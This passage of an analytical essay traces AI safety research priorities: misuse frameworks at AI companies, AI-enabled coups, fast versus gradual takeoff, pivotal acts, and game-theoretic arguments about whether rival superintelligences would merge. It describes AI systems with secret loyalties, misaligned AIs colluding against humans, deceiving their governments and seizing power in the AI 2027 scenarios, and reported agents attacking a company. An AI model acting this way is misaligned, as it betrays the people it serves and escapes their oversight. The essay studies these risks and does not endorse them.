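In February 2017, eight months after that paper appeared, experts on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity and counterterrorism met in Oxford to discuss malicious uses of AI. The meeting led to *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018), a report by 26 people. Seven of them were affiliated with Bostrom's institute and three worked at OpenAI. Two of the 26, Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt, had also co-written the paper on accidents.

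Brundage and colleagues looked at technology that already existed or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to make familiar attacks less laborious. Someone sending personalized fraudulent emails can reach only a few people because each message takes work, and automation would remove that limit. They also expected new kinds of attack, such as swarms of thousands of tiny drones that no team of human pilots could direct, and faked videos that sway public opinion. Among other remedies, they suggested assessing the risks of research before publication and exploring central licensing of access to AI systems. OpenAI staff helped write these two proposals, which were at odds with the openness that Altman had promised just over two years earlier.

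The report is also good evidence of past neglect, because insiders wrote it. According to its summary, "less attention has historically been paid" to malicious uses than to beneficial ones, and Brundage and colleagues described the AI safety literature as work on unintended harm. They excluded mass unemployment, races in which competing groups cut corners on safety, and conflicts that escalate because autonomous weapons act too fast. They called such threats "real, important, and urgent" but beyond the scope of the document. Misuse, previously listed as a related topic, was now the subject of a major report, while structural risk was left for others to study. Dafoe, one of the 26 co-authors, took up structural risk with Zwetsloot the following year.

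### Misuse sets the thresholds

Since 2023, AI companies have published frameworks that set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger precautions. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* announcement describes the original 2023 policy as a set of if-then commitments. If a model could help make biological weapons, for example, the company would add safeguards against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers needed to run a copy. In October 2024, Anthropic described planned safeguards that included vetting some users, filtering questions and answers in real time, and checking conversations afterwards. In March 2025, it added a threshold for models that could substantially help the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state.

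The beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from December 2023, covered cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, nuclear and radiological threats. The 2025 revision tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. The biological and chemical category is about people who would misuse a model, and the cybersecurity category largely is too.

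The companies have kept these priorities in 2026. Version 3.3 of Anthropic's policy, in effect since 26 May, revised the threshold for producing novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.0 had turned some of the company's earlier promises into recommendations for the whole industry, according to GovAI's analysis, *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. But protection against misuse is among Anthropic's firmest commitments, because the company still promises to keep its protections at the chemical and biological thresholds whatever its competitors do.

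Cybersecurity became the most pressing category at OpenAI. In August 2026, the company wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in a coming model called Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, it named Astra its first model at the Critical level, the highest in its framework.

### When the misuser is in charge

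Company safeguards mostly protect against misuse by customers and thieves. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, worried about more powerful people. They assessed the risk that a small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a country, and thought this could happen even in established democracies. Forethought published the report, and its summary, *AI-enabled coups*, lists heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the most advanced AI projects as the most likely culprits.

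The danger comes from removing the need for other people's help. *AI-enabled coups*, a forum version of the summary, points out that even dictators rely on soldiers and civil servants today. An AI workforce loyal to one leader could replace them. Kulveit and colleagues described the same dependence, but here someone would end it deliberately.

Davidson and colleagues identified two further risk factors. AI systems could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect, so that software that appears to serve a government actually serves whoever built it. A few people could also have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top human experts in weapons development, strategic planning or hacking, either because one project is far ahead of the others or because they control the best systems within a project.

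This reverses Yudkowsky's reasoning in 2004, when he treated the builders' motives as secondary because he expected them to lose control of the AI. The better researchers get at making AI obey its operator, the more the operator's motives matter. A leader who staged a coup with a perfectly obedient AI workforce would be using intent-aligned AI. Heads of state might also attempt such a coup, which undermines Alexander's hope that governments would stop a slow seizure of power.

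Misuse and misalignment can also combine. A commenter under the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argued that someone attempting such a coup would have to trust the AI and could not easily use other people to keep it in check. Misaligned systems could then seize power for themselves. If that is right, the calculation above wrongly treats the two risks as separate, and people who fear misaligned AI have another reason to prevent coups.

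### Does misuse now crowd out other risks?

One could also make the opposite complaint, that companies now prioritize preparing for bioweapons and hacking over addressing misalignment and structural harm. This had some basis in 2025. Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025) reported that when OpenAI revised its framework that April, it created separate "research" categories for the risks that a model might hide its abilities, evade safeguards or resist shutdown. The main categories were for areas where the company already had mature tests.

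The case is weaker in 2026. Anthropic now writes reports on the risk that its own models might sabotage its work. According to one reader's account, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI's cybersecurity threshold probably also triggers safeguards against misalignment when the company uses a model widely internally. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited both that incident and Astra's hacking ability as reasons to strengthen monitoring, alignment and containment. The skill that makes a model useful to a criminal also makes it more dangerous if it acts on its own, so work on one risk can help with the other.

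Structural risk fits these frameworks much less well. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company tracks a risk if it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and "instantaneous or irremediable". Gradual disempowerment is slow, but it could qualify as irremediable if Kulveit and colleagues are right about how hard it would be to reverse. The requirement that it be measurable is harder to meet, since they proposed several indicators but reported no values for them. A more basic obstacle is that a threshold applies to the abilities of one model. In the production web, each company could use a model that passes every test, and the harm would come from all of them adopting such models.

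Persuasion was the category in OpenAI's first framework closest to a risk for society as a whole, and it is not among the three areas in the 2025 version. Harmful manipulation appears in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. This suggests that a company favours dangers it can test one model at a time when the law doesn't require otherwise, though it doesn't prove that work on misuse took staff or money from other work.

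### For whom the charge holds

The charge of dismissing misuse is strongest against the circle around Yudkowsky from 2004 to about 2015. Their stated reason for ranking misuse low was sound if alignment was as hard as they believed, but it led them to offer little on the misuse of weaker AI. Machine-learning researchers neglected misuse only briefly, mostly as a division of labour. Two of the people who wrote the June 2016 paper on accidents had helped write a long report on malicious use by February 2018. Against AI companies since 2023, the charge is wrong about misuse by customers who want to build weapons or break into computers, but it still has force about misuse by the people at the top. OpenAI does not include seizure of power by insiders among the areas it tracks, and the leaders who would have to enforce a rule against it are among those Davidson and colleagues suspect.

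## Was the single-system focus caused by the maximizer model or by expecting a fast takeoff?

Yudkowsky (2013) wrote in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that he usually spoke of one AI taking off, not several, mainly because he expected an AI to get very large returns from using its intelligence to improve itself. He did not mention utility functions. Yudkowsky is one of the people the critics have in mind, and his unusually direct statement favours the rival explanation, that researchers concentrated on one system because they expected a fast local takeoff. Testing that explanation requires looking at how the takeoff argument works and whether people who rejected it chose different work.

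### Why one project might leap ahead

The idea goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines. It could build a still better one, and so on, in what he called an intelligence explosion.

Yudkowsky compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942. The reaction reached an average of 1.0006 new neutrons per neutron, and its output doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. The growth was that slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out with a delay. If the average had been 1.0006 without counting the delayed neutrons, the output would have doubled every tenth of a second.

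For AI, *k* stands for how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If it is below 1, each gain is smaller than the last, and life continues mostly as before. If it is slightly above 1, AI gradually speeds up the whole economy, perhaps until output doubles every few months. Yudkowsky thought this was roughly Hanson's view. If it is far above 1, the first AI to reach that level rewrites its own software, buys or steals more hardware, and then invents new manufacturing technology before anyone can react.

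His evidence for a high *k* came from human evolution. Human brains are only about four times as large as chimpanzee brains, yet humans are far more powerful. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to produce *Homo erectus*. People have also never been able to use the gains from science to give themselves bigger or faster brains, as an AI could.

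A fast takeoff does not have to be local. Yudkowsky argued that the country with the most knowledge doesn't keep pulling further ahead because knowledge crosses borders. China's economy was then growing by about 8% a year and Australia's by 3%, because China could cheaply import what others had already worked out. Early humans did pull away from chimpanzees, because their genes could not spread to another species.

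So a lot depends on whether AI projects are more like countries or species. In Yudkowsky's most local scenario, there are few leading projects, they keep their results secret, and their designs are too different for them to exchange improvements. A seven-day lead could then grow large enough for the first AI to shut down its competitors. In his most global scenario, there are many similar AIs, and an AI earns more by selling its discoveries to the others than by keeping them to itself. *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production*, a post on the same subject, also points out that rapid self-improvement is not enough to produce a singleton.

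Yudkowsky leaned towards the local scenario because he thought sufficiently high returns would override everything else. If somebody found a trick that produced superintelligence in five seconds, no competitor would find it in the same five seconds. The maximizer model also plays a part in his argument, because he claimed that a rational agent would refuse to sell such a discovery even for a billion dollars, since it could use the five seconds to take over the universe.

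### Hanson's and Christiano's replies

Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff speed on the blog Overcoming Bias in late 2008. In *Disjunctions, Antipredictions, Etc*, Yudkowsky (2008) suggested that an AI might go from below human ability to far above it in less than a week. A computer chip of the time could perform about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. He reasoned that the number of steps a takeoff would need was unknown and could be almost anything, so it was unlikely to fall in that narrow range. A takeoff would therefore probably take less than a week or more than a century. He admitted that this version of the argument was naive. It counts only computation, and an AI might also have to wait for factories, experiments or people.

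Hanson replied that an AI starting out unimportant would have to become more than 10^20 times as capable to take over the world, which he put at about sixty doublings in a week (10^20 is closer to 66 doublings). He was measuring capability by something like economic output. The world has nearly 10^10 people, so an AI that could overpower all of them would have to be about 10^10 times as productive as one person, and it would start out well below one person. Hardly any AI researcher or growth economist expected growth that fast.

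Yudkowsky rejected the figure. He expected that bringing an AI to the critical point would take some years, that the AI would then improve 100-fold to million-fold before it could develop molecular nanotechnology, and that it would improve further after that. He also said his argument would still hold if the takeoff lasted two years. Hanson objected that if people noticed after one year, they would have another year to destroy the AI. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years was difficult but hardly unheard of.

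In a live debate in 2011, Hanson argued that farming and industry each made the world economy grow a hundred or more times faster, but the places that started first gained only a modest advantage because others copied them or traded with them. Yudkowsky replied that AI projects wrote their own code and did little trading or borrowing among themselves, like species that cannot exchange genes. Hanson still thought there was a small chance that Yudkowsky was right, and he thought somebody should work on that possibility.

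In *What are reasonable AI fears*, Hanson (2023) later broke the local scenario into three parts, each of them rare: a sudden large advance, a technology that improves abilities across the board, and a powerful technology that one project keeps secret for long. If each has a 10% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is 1 in 1,000. But a commenter pointed out that the first two probably go together, since an AI that can improve itself would make sudden progress. If they always occurred together, the chance of all three would be 1 in 100.

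Christiano made the best-known case for a gradual takeoff in his essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). He thought an intelligence explosion was very likely, but that before anyone built an incredibly powerful AI, somebody would build a slightly worse one that already transformed the economy. He defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, which people would notice. He thought the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans was misleading evidence for a fast takeoff, because evolution had not been selecting for the ability to build a civilization, whereas AI developers try to make useful systems at every stage.

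In written comments on the essay, Yudkowsky objected that Christiano had misunderstood him. He expected growth to stay at about 5% a year until everybody suddenly died, rather than rise steeply to 3,000%. If he is right, the danger would not show up in economic statistics beforehand.

### How a short lead becomes a large one

Suppose two projects both improve at the same rate, so that the ability of their AI doubles every *d* months, and one is *L* months ahead. At any moment, the leader's AI is more capable by a factor of

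2^(L/d)

A lead of four months then means very different things at different speeds:

| Ability doubles every | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 16 times |
| half a month | 256 times |

This is why people who expect a fast takeoff also tend to expect one winner. If doubling times shorten as AI improves, the leader also reaches the faster stage first, and the gap widens further. Hanson's argument about copying concerns *L*, because a rival that can buy, steal or imitate the leader's improvements falls less far behind.

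But being 16 times as capable may not be enough for an AI to defeat everyone else. The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein modelled when a lead would result in dominance. In their simplest model, the first AI attacks as soon as it can, and the second prepares a defence as soon as it can. The first wins if its attack takes less time than the second's lag and defence preparation combined. For example, if the second AI starts two months later and needs one month to prepare, the first wins if its attack takes less than three months.

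The model assumes that takeoff lasts equally long for both AIs, so its length drops out of the calculation. A faster takeoff can still matter if it produces an AI that needs less time to attack. In one of their illustrations, someone who thinks the lag will probably be months, while attacks and defences take days, might reasonably put the chance of a single winner at 92% or more. This result depends on the assumption that every attack on an undefended rival succeeds, but it shows that a short lead can be enough to produce a single winner if attacks are quick.

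### From one winner to one research problem

Yudkowsky (2008) had drawn the practical conclusion in a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Some dangers are manageable if most people behave well, because the few who do not can cause only limited harm. But if one careless AI project could kill everyone, persuading most projects to be careful would not be enough. One careful team might be enough, though, if the first AI to reach some threshold determines what happens afterwards. That team would have to succeed on its first try, before anyone less careful reached the threshold.

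He thought sharp jumps in intelligence were the most likely outcome, but his plan did not depend on being sure. A plan made for slowly improving AIs would fail catastrophically if a sharp jump came, whereas preparing for a jump would leave people better off even if none came, and they could then switch to making most AIs safe. He named the alternative and set it aside because of the first-mover effect. This is the strongest evidence that beliefs about takeoff determined what at least one leading researcher worked on.

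The argument underestimates the risk of waiting. In the same chapter, Yudkowsky wrote that winning over a majority takes enormous effort and is only sometimes feasible, even with decades to do it. Anyone who puts off that work until it is clear that no jump is coming may have too little time left.

His organization, MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, had the same priority. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues described its aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from an intelligence explosion. *AI Risk and Opportunity*, an early series of posts on strategy, recommended starting with articles on the intelligence explosion and listed forming a team to build a friendly AI among the options for reducing the risk.

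### Pivotal acts

The idea of a pivotal act came from similar reasoning. In a December 2017 fundraising post, MIRI worked backwards from a good long-term future. It said humanity would first have to get through a period of acute risk, in which any of several projects could cause a catastrophe, and it hoped somebody would build the least powerful aligned AI that could end that period.

Yudkowsky gave a blunter version in *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons for pessimism that he posted in June 2022. Computer chips are everywhere and knowledge spreads, so he expected that two years after one project could destroy the world, five more would be able to. A careful project could not solve this by building only a weak, safe AI, because somebody else would build a stronger one. It would have to use its AI for something large enough to stop the others. His usual example was destroying all the specialized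 chips that AI runs on. He said he would not recommend this, and used it to indicate roughly how powerful the AI would have to be.

In this version, the danger comes from many competing projects. Muehlhauser and Bostrom had also warned in *Why We Need Friendly AI* that if one team built a superintelligent AI and managed to confine it, less cautious teams would probably be close behind. But the proposed solution depends on a single system whose owners can, for a time, overpower or outmanoeuvre everyone else. If takeoff is gradual, rivals will have AI almost as good and may be able to resist.

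Hanson had raised the political problem in 2008, when he told Yudkowsky that many people would regard an attempt to build an AI to take over the world as an act of war against them, however good the AI's values were. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair because the AI would act on everyone's considered wishes. He compared the objection to accusing George Washington of being a tyrant who happened to want democracy.

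Critch made a related objection in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* (2022). He thought that a company which planned to shut down all its competitors by force would damage itself, because outsiders would have good reason to distrust it. He also thought that even if somebody has to stop dangerous projects, it doesn't have to be the company that built the first powerful AI. The company could instead show governments what its system can do and ask them to make and enforce rules. In a later post he distinguished a pivotal act, which one group carries out, from a pivotal process, in which many institutions take part.

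Nate Soares, who then led MIRI, doubted that governments would respond well to a frightening demonstration. In a post later that year, he pointed out that even after Covid-19, governments had not banned research that makes viruses more dangerous. Yudkowsky's list contains another reply, that nobody had managed to name an act weak enough to be safe and strong enough to stop everybody else.

Soares's example shows that governments can fail to act after a disaster, but governments have also restricted dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The plan for a pivotal act also depends on something unproven, an AI that is both extremely powerful and reliably aligned. People who are pessimistic about governments still have to explain why they expect one company to do better.

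### People who held one belief without the other

If the maximizer model caused the focus on one system, people who used the model should have focused on one system even if they expected a gradual takeoff. Hanson expected a gradual takeoff and was comfortable with models of rational agents. When Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models were full of opaque agents assumed to resemble humans, Hanson replied that economists usually can't tell whether the agents in their models are AIs or people. Yet he rejected the idea that a single system would win, and he wrote about an economy with vast numbers of digital minds. Much of the Center on Long-Term Risk's work also used rational agents to study conflict between AIs.

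Rejecting a fast takeoff did not necessarily lead people to study the risks that critics say were neglected. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources for something else in the meantime. In Marginal Revolution's *Robin Hanson on AI and existential risk* (2023), he expected many organizations to supply many AIs, with law and competition pushing them to behave well. If everyone in AI safety had agreed with him in 2008, there might have been less research on every kind of AI risk, including risks from many agents.

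Eric Drexler rejected both the picture of one maximizing agent and the expectation of a single winner. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a report from Bostrom's institute, he argued that developers could automate AI research by using many systems that each do a limited task. Together, these systems could improve very quickly without any one of them becoming an agent with long-term goals. His work partly fits the critics' account, because he gave up the single-agent agenda along with the picture of one maximizing agent. But he gave up the single winner at the same time, so we can't tell from his case which of the two changes mattered.

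Christiano, who expected many powerful AIs, is the clearest example of someone who focused on aligning one system without expecting a fast local takeoff. The 2016 paper on accidents by Amodei and colleagues did not rely on a fast takeoff either. Neither the maximizer model nor expecting a fast takeoff explains these cases very well. Working on one system is also the natural place to start for anyone who builds AI systems or wants to delegate to them.

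Someone who thinks a gradual takeoff is more likely could also still work mainly on the fast one. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Future Suffering* discusses both whether a gradual takeoff is more likely and whether work has more impact in fast-takeoff scenarios. If few people are preparing for a danger that leaves no time to react, one more person might make a large difference.

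Yudkowsky had another reason to focus on aligning a single AI, which would have held even if he had changed his mind about takeoff. In the 2008 debate, he said he also feared takeoffs with many AIs, because the AIs could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. In 2013 he added that somebody would still have to solve the technical problem of building a friendly AI before such a takeoff. If one AI in a million were friendly, it might secure a millionth of the universe for things people value, which he thought would satisfy most of what many people want.

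The belief in a fast takeoff therefore explains the choices of Yudkowsky and MIRI much better than the maximizer model does, since Yudkowsky gave that belief as his reason more than once. The model played a smaller role. It was why they expected the first AI to try to stop its rivals, and it made what that AI's goal should be the main research problem. Without the model, people expecting a fast takeoff might have worried more about who owned the first system. Neither explains the choices of researchers like Christiano as well as their belief that alignment is needed however many AIs there are.

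### The takeoff belief in late 2026

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, counted 17 changes in which AI model was in the lead between February 2024 and June 2026, or about one every seven weeks. Models whose weights anyone can download trailed the best ones by about four months. In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic estimated that the length of the tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. At that rate, a model four months behind the best can complete tasks about half as long.

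These figures look more like Hanson's world of competitors with similar abilities than like a secret project in a basement. The current situation matches parts of both scenarios Yudkowsky described in 2013. As in his global scenario, most leading language models share one basic design, the transformer, and developers learn a great deal from each other's products. But as in his local scenario, only a few companies lead the field, and they no longer publish most of what they know about their best systems. Yudkowsky had already moved somewhat towards Hanson's view in 2013, because open-source chess programs had shown how much faster progress can be when people share improvements.

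Still, the figures mostly describe a period in which people did nearly all the research. In September 2026, Anthropic said that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. That month, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated research intern, a system that can do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People there still set the priorities. Both companies were measuring their own products, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings, so these reports are weak evidence of how much faster research has become. But they describe the beginning of the feedback loop that Good imagined.

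Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers whether such a loop could run on software improvements alone. If it could, a shortage of chips would not slow it down, and dangerous abilities might appear very suddenly. The frequent changes of leader do not rule this out, since Yudkowsky never claimed that the eventual winner would be far ahead beforehand, and his own example was a lead of seven days.

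A fall in the doubling time at one company while its rivals stay months behind would support him now. If the doubling time fell from four months to one and the lag stayed at four months, the company's advantage would rise from 2 times to 16 times. Published results might not show this soon enough, because they cover only the models that companies release. If all the leading companies automate their research at about the same time and continue to learn from each other, the lag could shrink along with the doubling time. The advantage would still be 2 times if both fell from four months to one.

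## Would a world of many superintelligences act like a single agent?

If several companies build superintelligence within a few months of each other, no single project gets the decisive lead that Yudkowsky feared. The superintelligences might still see that fighting each other would be wasteful, and agree to pursue a goal that combines their separate goals. People would then, in effect, face a single agent. If that happened soon after takeoff, researchers who prepared for one maximizer would have prepared for the right problem, whether or not takeoff was local.

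Yudkowsky has long believed something like this. It lies behind his 2008 remark that many AIs could easily coordinate to cut humans out of their legal systems. In *AGI Ruin* he imagined 20 superintelligences with different utility functions, and thought they would naturally cooperate and leave humanity out, because people can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code. He also thought any plan to play AIs off against each other would stop working once they could coordinate in this way.

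The argument that superintelligences would merge gives a reason to focus on one agent, however fast takeoff is. It relies on the maximizer model more than the takeoff argument does, because the case for merging comes from what ideal maximizers would do.

### How two utility functions become one

Suppose two equally strong AIs each want as much of the world's resources as possible, and a war would destroy a fifth of those resources. If they fight, each has an even chance of winning the remaining 80%, so each gets 40% on average. If they instead divide everything equally, each gets 50%. They might do better still by pooling their resources, because each could then do the work it does best.

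A joint plan is Pareto-optimal if no other plan would be better for one party without being worse for another. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about such plans. If the parties agree about what each plan would probably lead to, then a Pareto-optimal plan is one that maximizes the expected value of

w₁ × U₁ + w₂ × U₂

where U₁ and U₂ are the parties' utility functions, and w₁ and w₂ are fixed weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

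To see why, we can plot each plan as a point, with the first party's expected utility on the horizontal axis and the second party's on the vertical axis. Because the parties can also toss a weighted coin to choose between two plans, the points fill a shape with no dents. Pareto-optimal plans lie on its upper-right edge. Through any point on that edge, we can draw a straight line that leaves the whole shape on one side, and the slope of that line gives the weights.

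Critch and Russell (2017), in *Servant of Many Masters*, used the example of a robot that divides a cake between Alice and Bob. Each of them values a whole cake at 30, half a cake at 20 and no cake at 0. If the robot weights their values equally, splitting the cake scores 20 and giving it all to one person scores 15, so the robot splits it. If Alice's weight is above two thirds, she gets the whole cake.

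To an onlooker, this robot looks like an expected utility maximizer. Twenty superintelligences that shared their beliefs and settled on a Pareto-optimal plan would also look like one maximizer, whose utility function is a weighted sum of their 20 utility functions. If none of those functions included human welfare, the sum would not include it either.

The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Every choice of weights gives an efficient plan, including the plan in which Alice always gets everything. So the agents are still rivals, and they have to settle how much each agent's goals count.

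### Agents that disagree about the facts

Harsanyi's result requires shared beliefs, and Critch and Russell worked out what happens without them. Suppose a robot will divide a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value the whole cake at 30 and half of it at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, Bob is 90% sure that it will be green, and neither cares about the colour. They could tell the robot to give the whole cake to Alice if it is red and to Bob if it is green. Each then expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, which is better than the 20 from splitting it. A robot that gives fixed weights to their utilities can't carry out this plan, and every plan it can carry out looks worse to at least one of them.

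The weights therefore have to change, and Critch and Russell proved that a Pareto-optimal robot multiplies each party's weight by the probability that party had assigned to what the robot has since observed. Suppose the weights start out equal, and the robot observes something to which the first party assigned probability 0.8 and the second 0.2. The products are 0.4 and 0.1. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give weights of 0.8 and 0.2. After a second observation like this, the weights are about 0.94 and 0.06. This is the same arithmetic as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs on evidence. In the cake example, a red cake raises Alice's weight to 0.9, so she gets all of it.

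A merged AI of this kind would still follow a single plan, but its goals would drift towards those of whichever party predicted better. Suppose a person and a superintelligence start with equal weights, and the person gives probability 0.5 to each of 20 successive observations while the AI gives 0.6. The person's weight falls to about 2.5%, even though both sides thought the contract fair when they signed it. The person might avoid this by adopting the AI's forecasts, which would keep the weights equal. But Critch and Russell assumed that the parties know each other's beliefs and no longer revise their own in response to the disagreement.

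They also assumed that the parties want a joint plan and will stick to it, and pointed out that such a contract helps only if the parties remain willing to uphold it after their implicit bets have been settled. Critch, one of the best-known critics of the field's single-agent focus, thus helped develop the mathematics that supports the strongest defence of that focus. He wrote that his main motivation was to prevent two nations from racing to build separate military AIs because they couldn't agree on how a shared one should behave.

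### A treaty between two AIs

The best-known story of such a merger is in AI 2027, a detailed fictional forecast from 2025. In one of its two endings, the leading American AI, Agent-5, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent-2, pursue goals their makers did not intend. DeepCent-2 recognizes that Agent-5 is doing what DeepCent-2 would do if it could. Their goals differ, but they agree to support each other against the humans. Each then convinces its own side that the other country is building terrifying weapons, so the generals give the AIs a larger role.

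In 2029, the two governments sign a peace deal that the AIs have proposed. A jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, replaces both AIs. Its stated purpose is to help both countries flourish, but it actually pursues a compromise between the two AIs' own goals. In 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In this story, neither side has to trust the other's good intentions, because the replacement happens gradually and each side can monitor the other. Suppose each side has 100 units of computing infrastructure, and one side breaks the treaty when the replacement is 30% complete. It would have 70 units fighting for it and 130 against it, because its 30 units that already run the new AI would join the other side's 100. If it waited until the replacement was 80% complete, the split would be 20 against 180. Cheating becomes less attractive as the replacement proceeds, so the risk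 is greatest at the start.

The forecasters thought that nobody could design such a successor today, but that it would be easy once somebody knew how to give a superintelligence a chosen goal. So the AIs can't merge safely until they have solved the alignment problem for themselves. Before then, AIs could be strong enough to do enormous damage to each other and to people, but unable to build a successor that they all trust.

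A follow-up story, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), describes a much harder merger. Two misaligned AIs first form something like a corporate merger by spreading copies of both throughout one Chinese company. The arrangement holds because neither can seize power alone. They later threaten war against the United States and its AI, Elara-3, which is loyal to its makers. The three AIs agree to divide outer space. One misaligned AI gets 50% and the other gets 25%, while Elara-3 and the humans it serves get the remaining 25%, and Elara-3 also gets Earth.

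Here too the AIs design a Consensus-1 to enforce the agreement, but it takes nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the new system. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90% of the world's AI computing power and cut the fast connections between the remaining chips. Auditors then use tamper-resistant devices on the servers to check that nobody is training AI there, and governments lift the limits on connections. The treaty also requires mass surveillance to look for hidden weapons. The economy suffers badly, and the deal could collapse at any time.

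The two stories are not independent evidence that rival AIs would merge, because the second took Consensus-1 from the first, as its author admitted. He tried an ending without Consensus-1 and another in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but ran into problems with both. He wasn't sure whether these problems reflected something real or his own lack of imagination. He also thought the deal could plausibly fall apart and lead to world war, and said he chose the peaceful version largely because it was easier to model.

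### Why rational agents might still fight

In 1995 the political scientist James Fearon asked why rational states ever go to war, when both could avoid the losses from fighting by settling beforehand. Suppose A and B both want something worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting. A's expected gain from war is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5, and B's is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. Any deal that gives A a share between 0.5 and 0.7 is better for both than fighting. The width of this range equals the two sides' combined losses from fighting, so more destructive weapons should make it easier to find a deal. This is the strongest part of the case that superintelligences would merge, since a war between them could be extremely destructive.

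But the range of acceptable deals can vanish if they disagree about who would win. Suppose B thinks A's chance is only 0.3. B then expects 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6 from fighting and demands at least that much, while A still demands at least 0.5. Their demands add up to 1.1, which is more than the 1 available, so no deal satisfies both. This happens whenever A rates its own chance of winning higher than B does by more than their combined losses from fighting. Here the gap is 0.3 and the combined losses are 0.2.

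Superintelligences might not reach agreement by comparing their evidence. A weak AI gains by claiming to be strong, so such claims are poor evidence, and proving strength can mean losing an advantage. For example, if AI A's advantage over AI B is a flaw it has found in B's software, showing B the flaw lets B repair it.

Critch and Russell's result suggests that the two sides could get around this by betting. They could agree to let a simulated war decide who takes everything. A would expect 0.6 from the simulation, compared with 0.5 from a real war, and B would expect 0.7 compared with 0.6. But the loser would still have its weapons. If A lost the simulation by bad luck, keeping its word would leave it with nothing, while it would still expect about 0.5 from a real war. The bet works only if both sides can make their promises impossible to break.

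Fearon's other explanation for war is that the parties can't bind themselves in this way. The problem is worst when power is shifting. Suppose A's chance of winning is 0.6 today and will be 0.9 next year. Whatever they agree to now, next year A can insist on at least 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which leaves B with at most 0.2. B can expect 0.3 from fighting today, so unless it gains a lot during the year, it does better by attacking now. A fast takeoff would produce this kind of shift.

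Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein think both of Fearon's obstacles would exist between rival AIs. The weaker AI has no reason to make concessions, because the stronger one would still gain by attacking after accepting them. Anything the weaker AI hands over may also strengthen its rival. They allow an exception for AIs designed with basic drives to tell the truth and keep agreements, but note that such AIs would not be expected utility maximizers. So the argument for merging relies on the maximizer model, but the model also gives a strong reason to doubt that merging would happen, since a maximizer keeps a promise only as long as doing so serves its goals.

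A maximizer might get around this by rewriting itself so that it cannot break the promise. Theorems about program equilibrium show that agents that can read each other's code can sometimes cooperate where ordinary players would not. But the code an agent shows may not be the code that controls its actions, as Clifton noticed with robots, and a second copy could exist in a hidden data center. Inspecting software doesn't rule out either possibility, so the story from the AI Futures Project includes physical inspections and special chips.

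### Racing to commit first

A further problem is that agents able to make binding promises can also bind themselves to demands. In the example where both sides know that A's chance is 0.6, suppose they would normally agree to 0.6 for A and 0.4 for B. If A first commits to fight unless it gets 0.7, B can do no better than accept the remaining 0.3, which is as much as it would expect from war. If B commits first, it can get 0.5 in the same way.

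If both commit before learning what the other has done, their demands add up to 1.2 and they fight. A then gets 0.5, the same as if it had given in to B's demand. So committing raises A's share from 0.6 to 0.7 if B has not committed, and leaves A no worse off if B has. B also gains by committing if A has not, and loses nothing if A has. Both therefore have a reason to commit, and if both do, the war leaves them with a total of 0.8 instead of the 1 they could have shared.

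If the demands were a little below these limits, giving in would be slightly better than fighting, so each side would have something to lose by being stubborn. But going first would still be an advantage. Clifton worried about this kind of conflict between AIs that could rewrite their own code. Being more intelligent doesn't clearly help, because an AI that expects its rival to give way to firm commitments has a reason to commit early, before it has thought through the consequences. If it waits to learn more, it may find that its rival has already committed.

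Careful commitments to a fair split could prevent such a race, and programs that renegotiate could make the resulting war less destructive. Someone who expects superintelligences to merge must assume they will find such solutions before any of them makes a rash commitment. That is plausible for very capable agents with plenty of time, but much less so for the first superintelligences, which would be deciding during a race.

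### Peace without a merger

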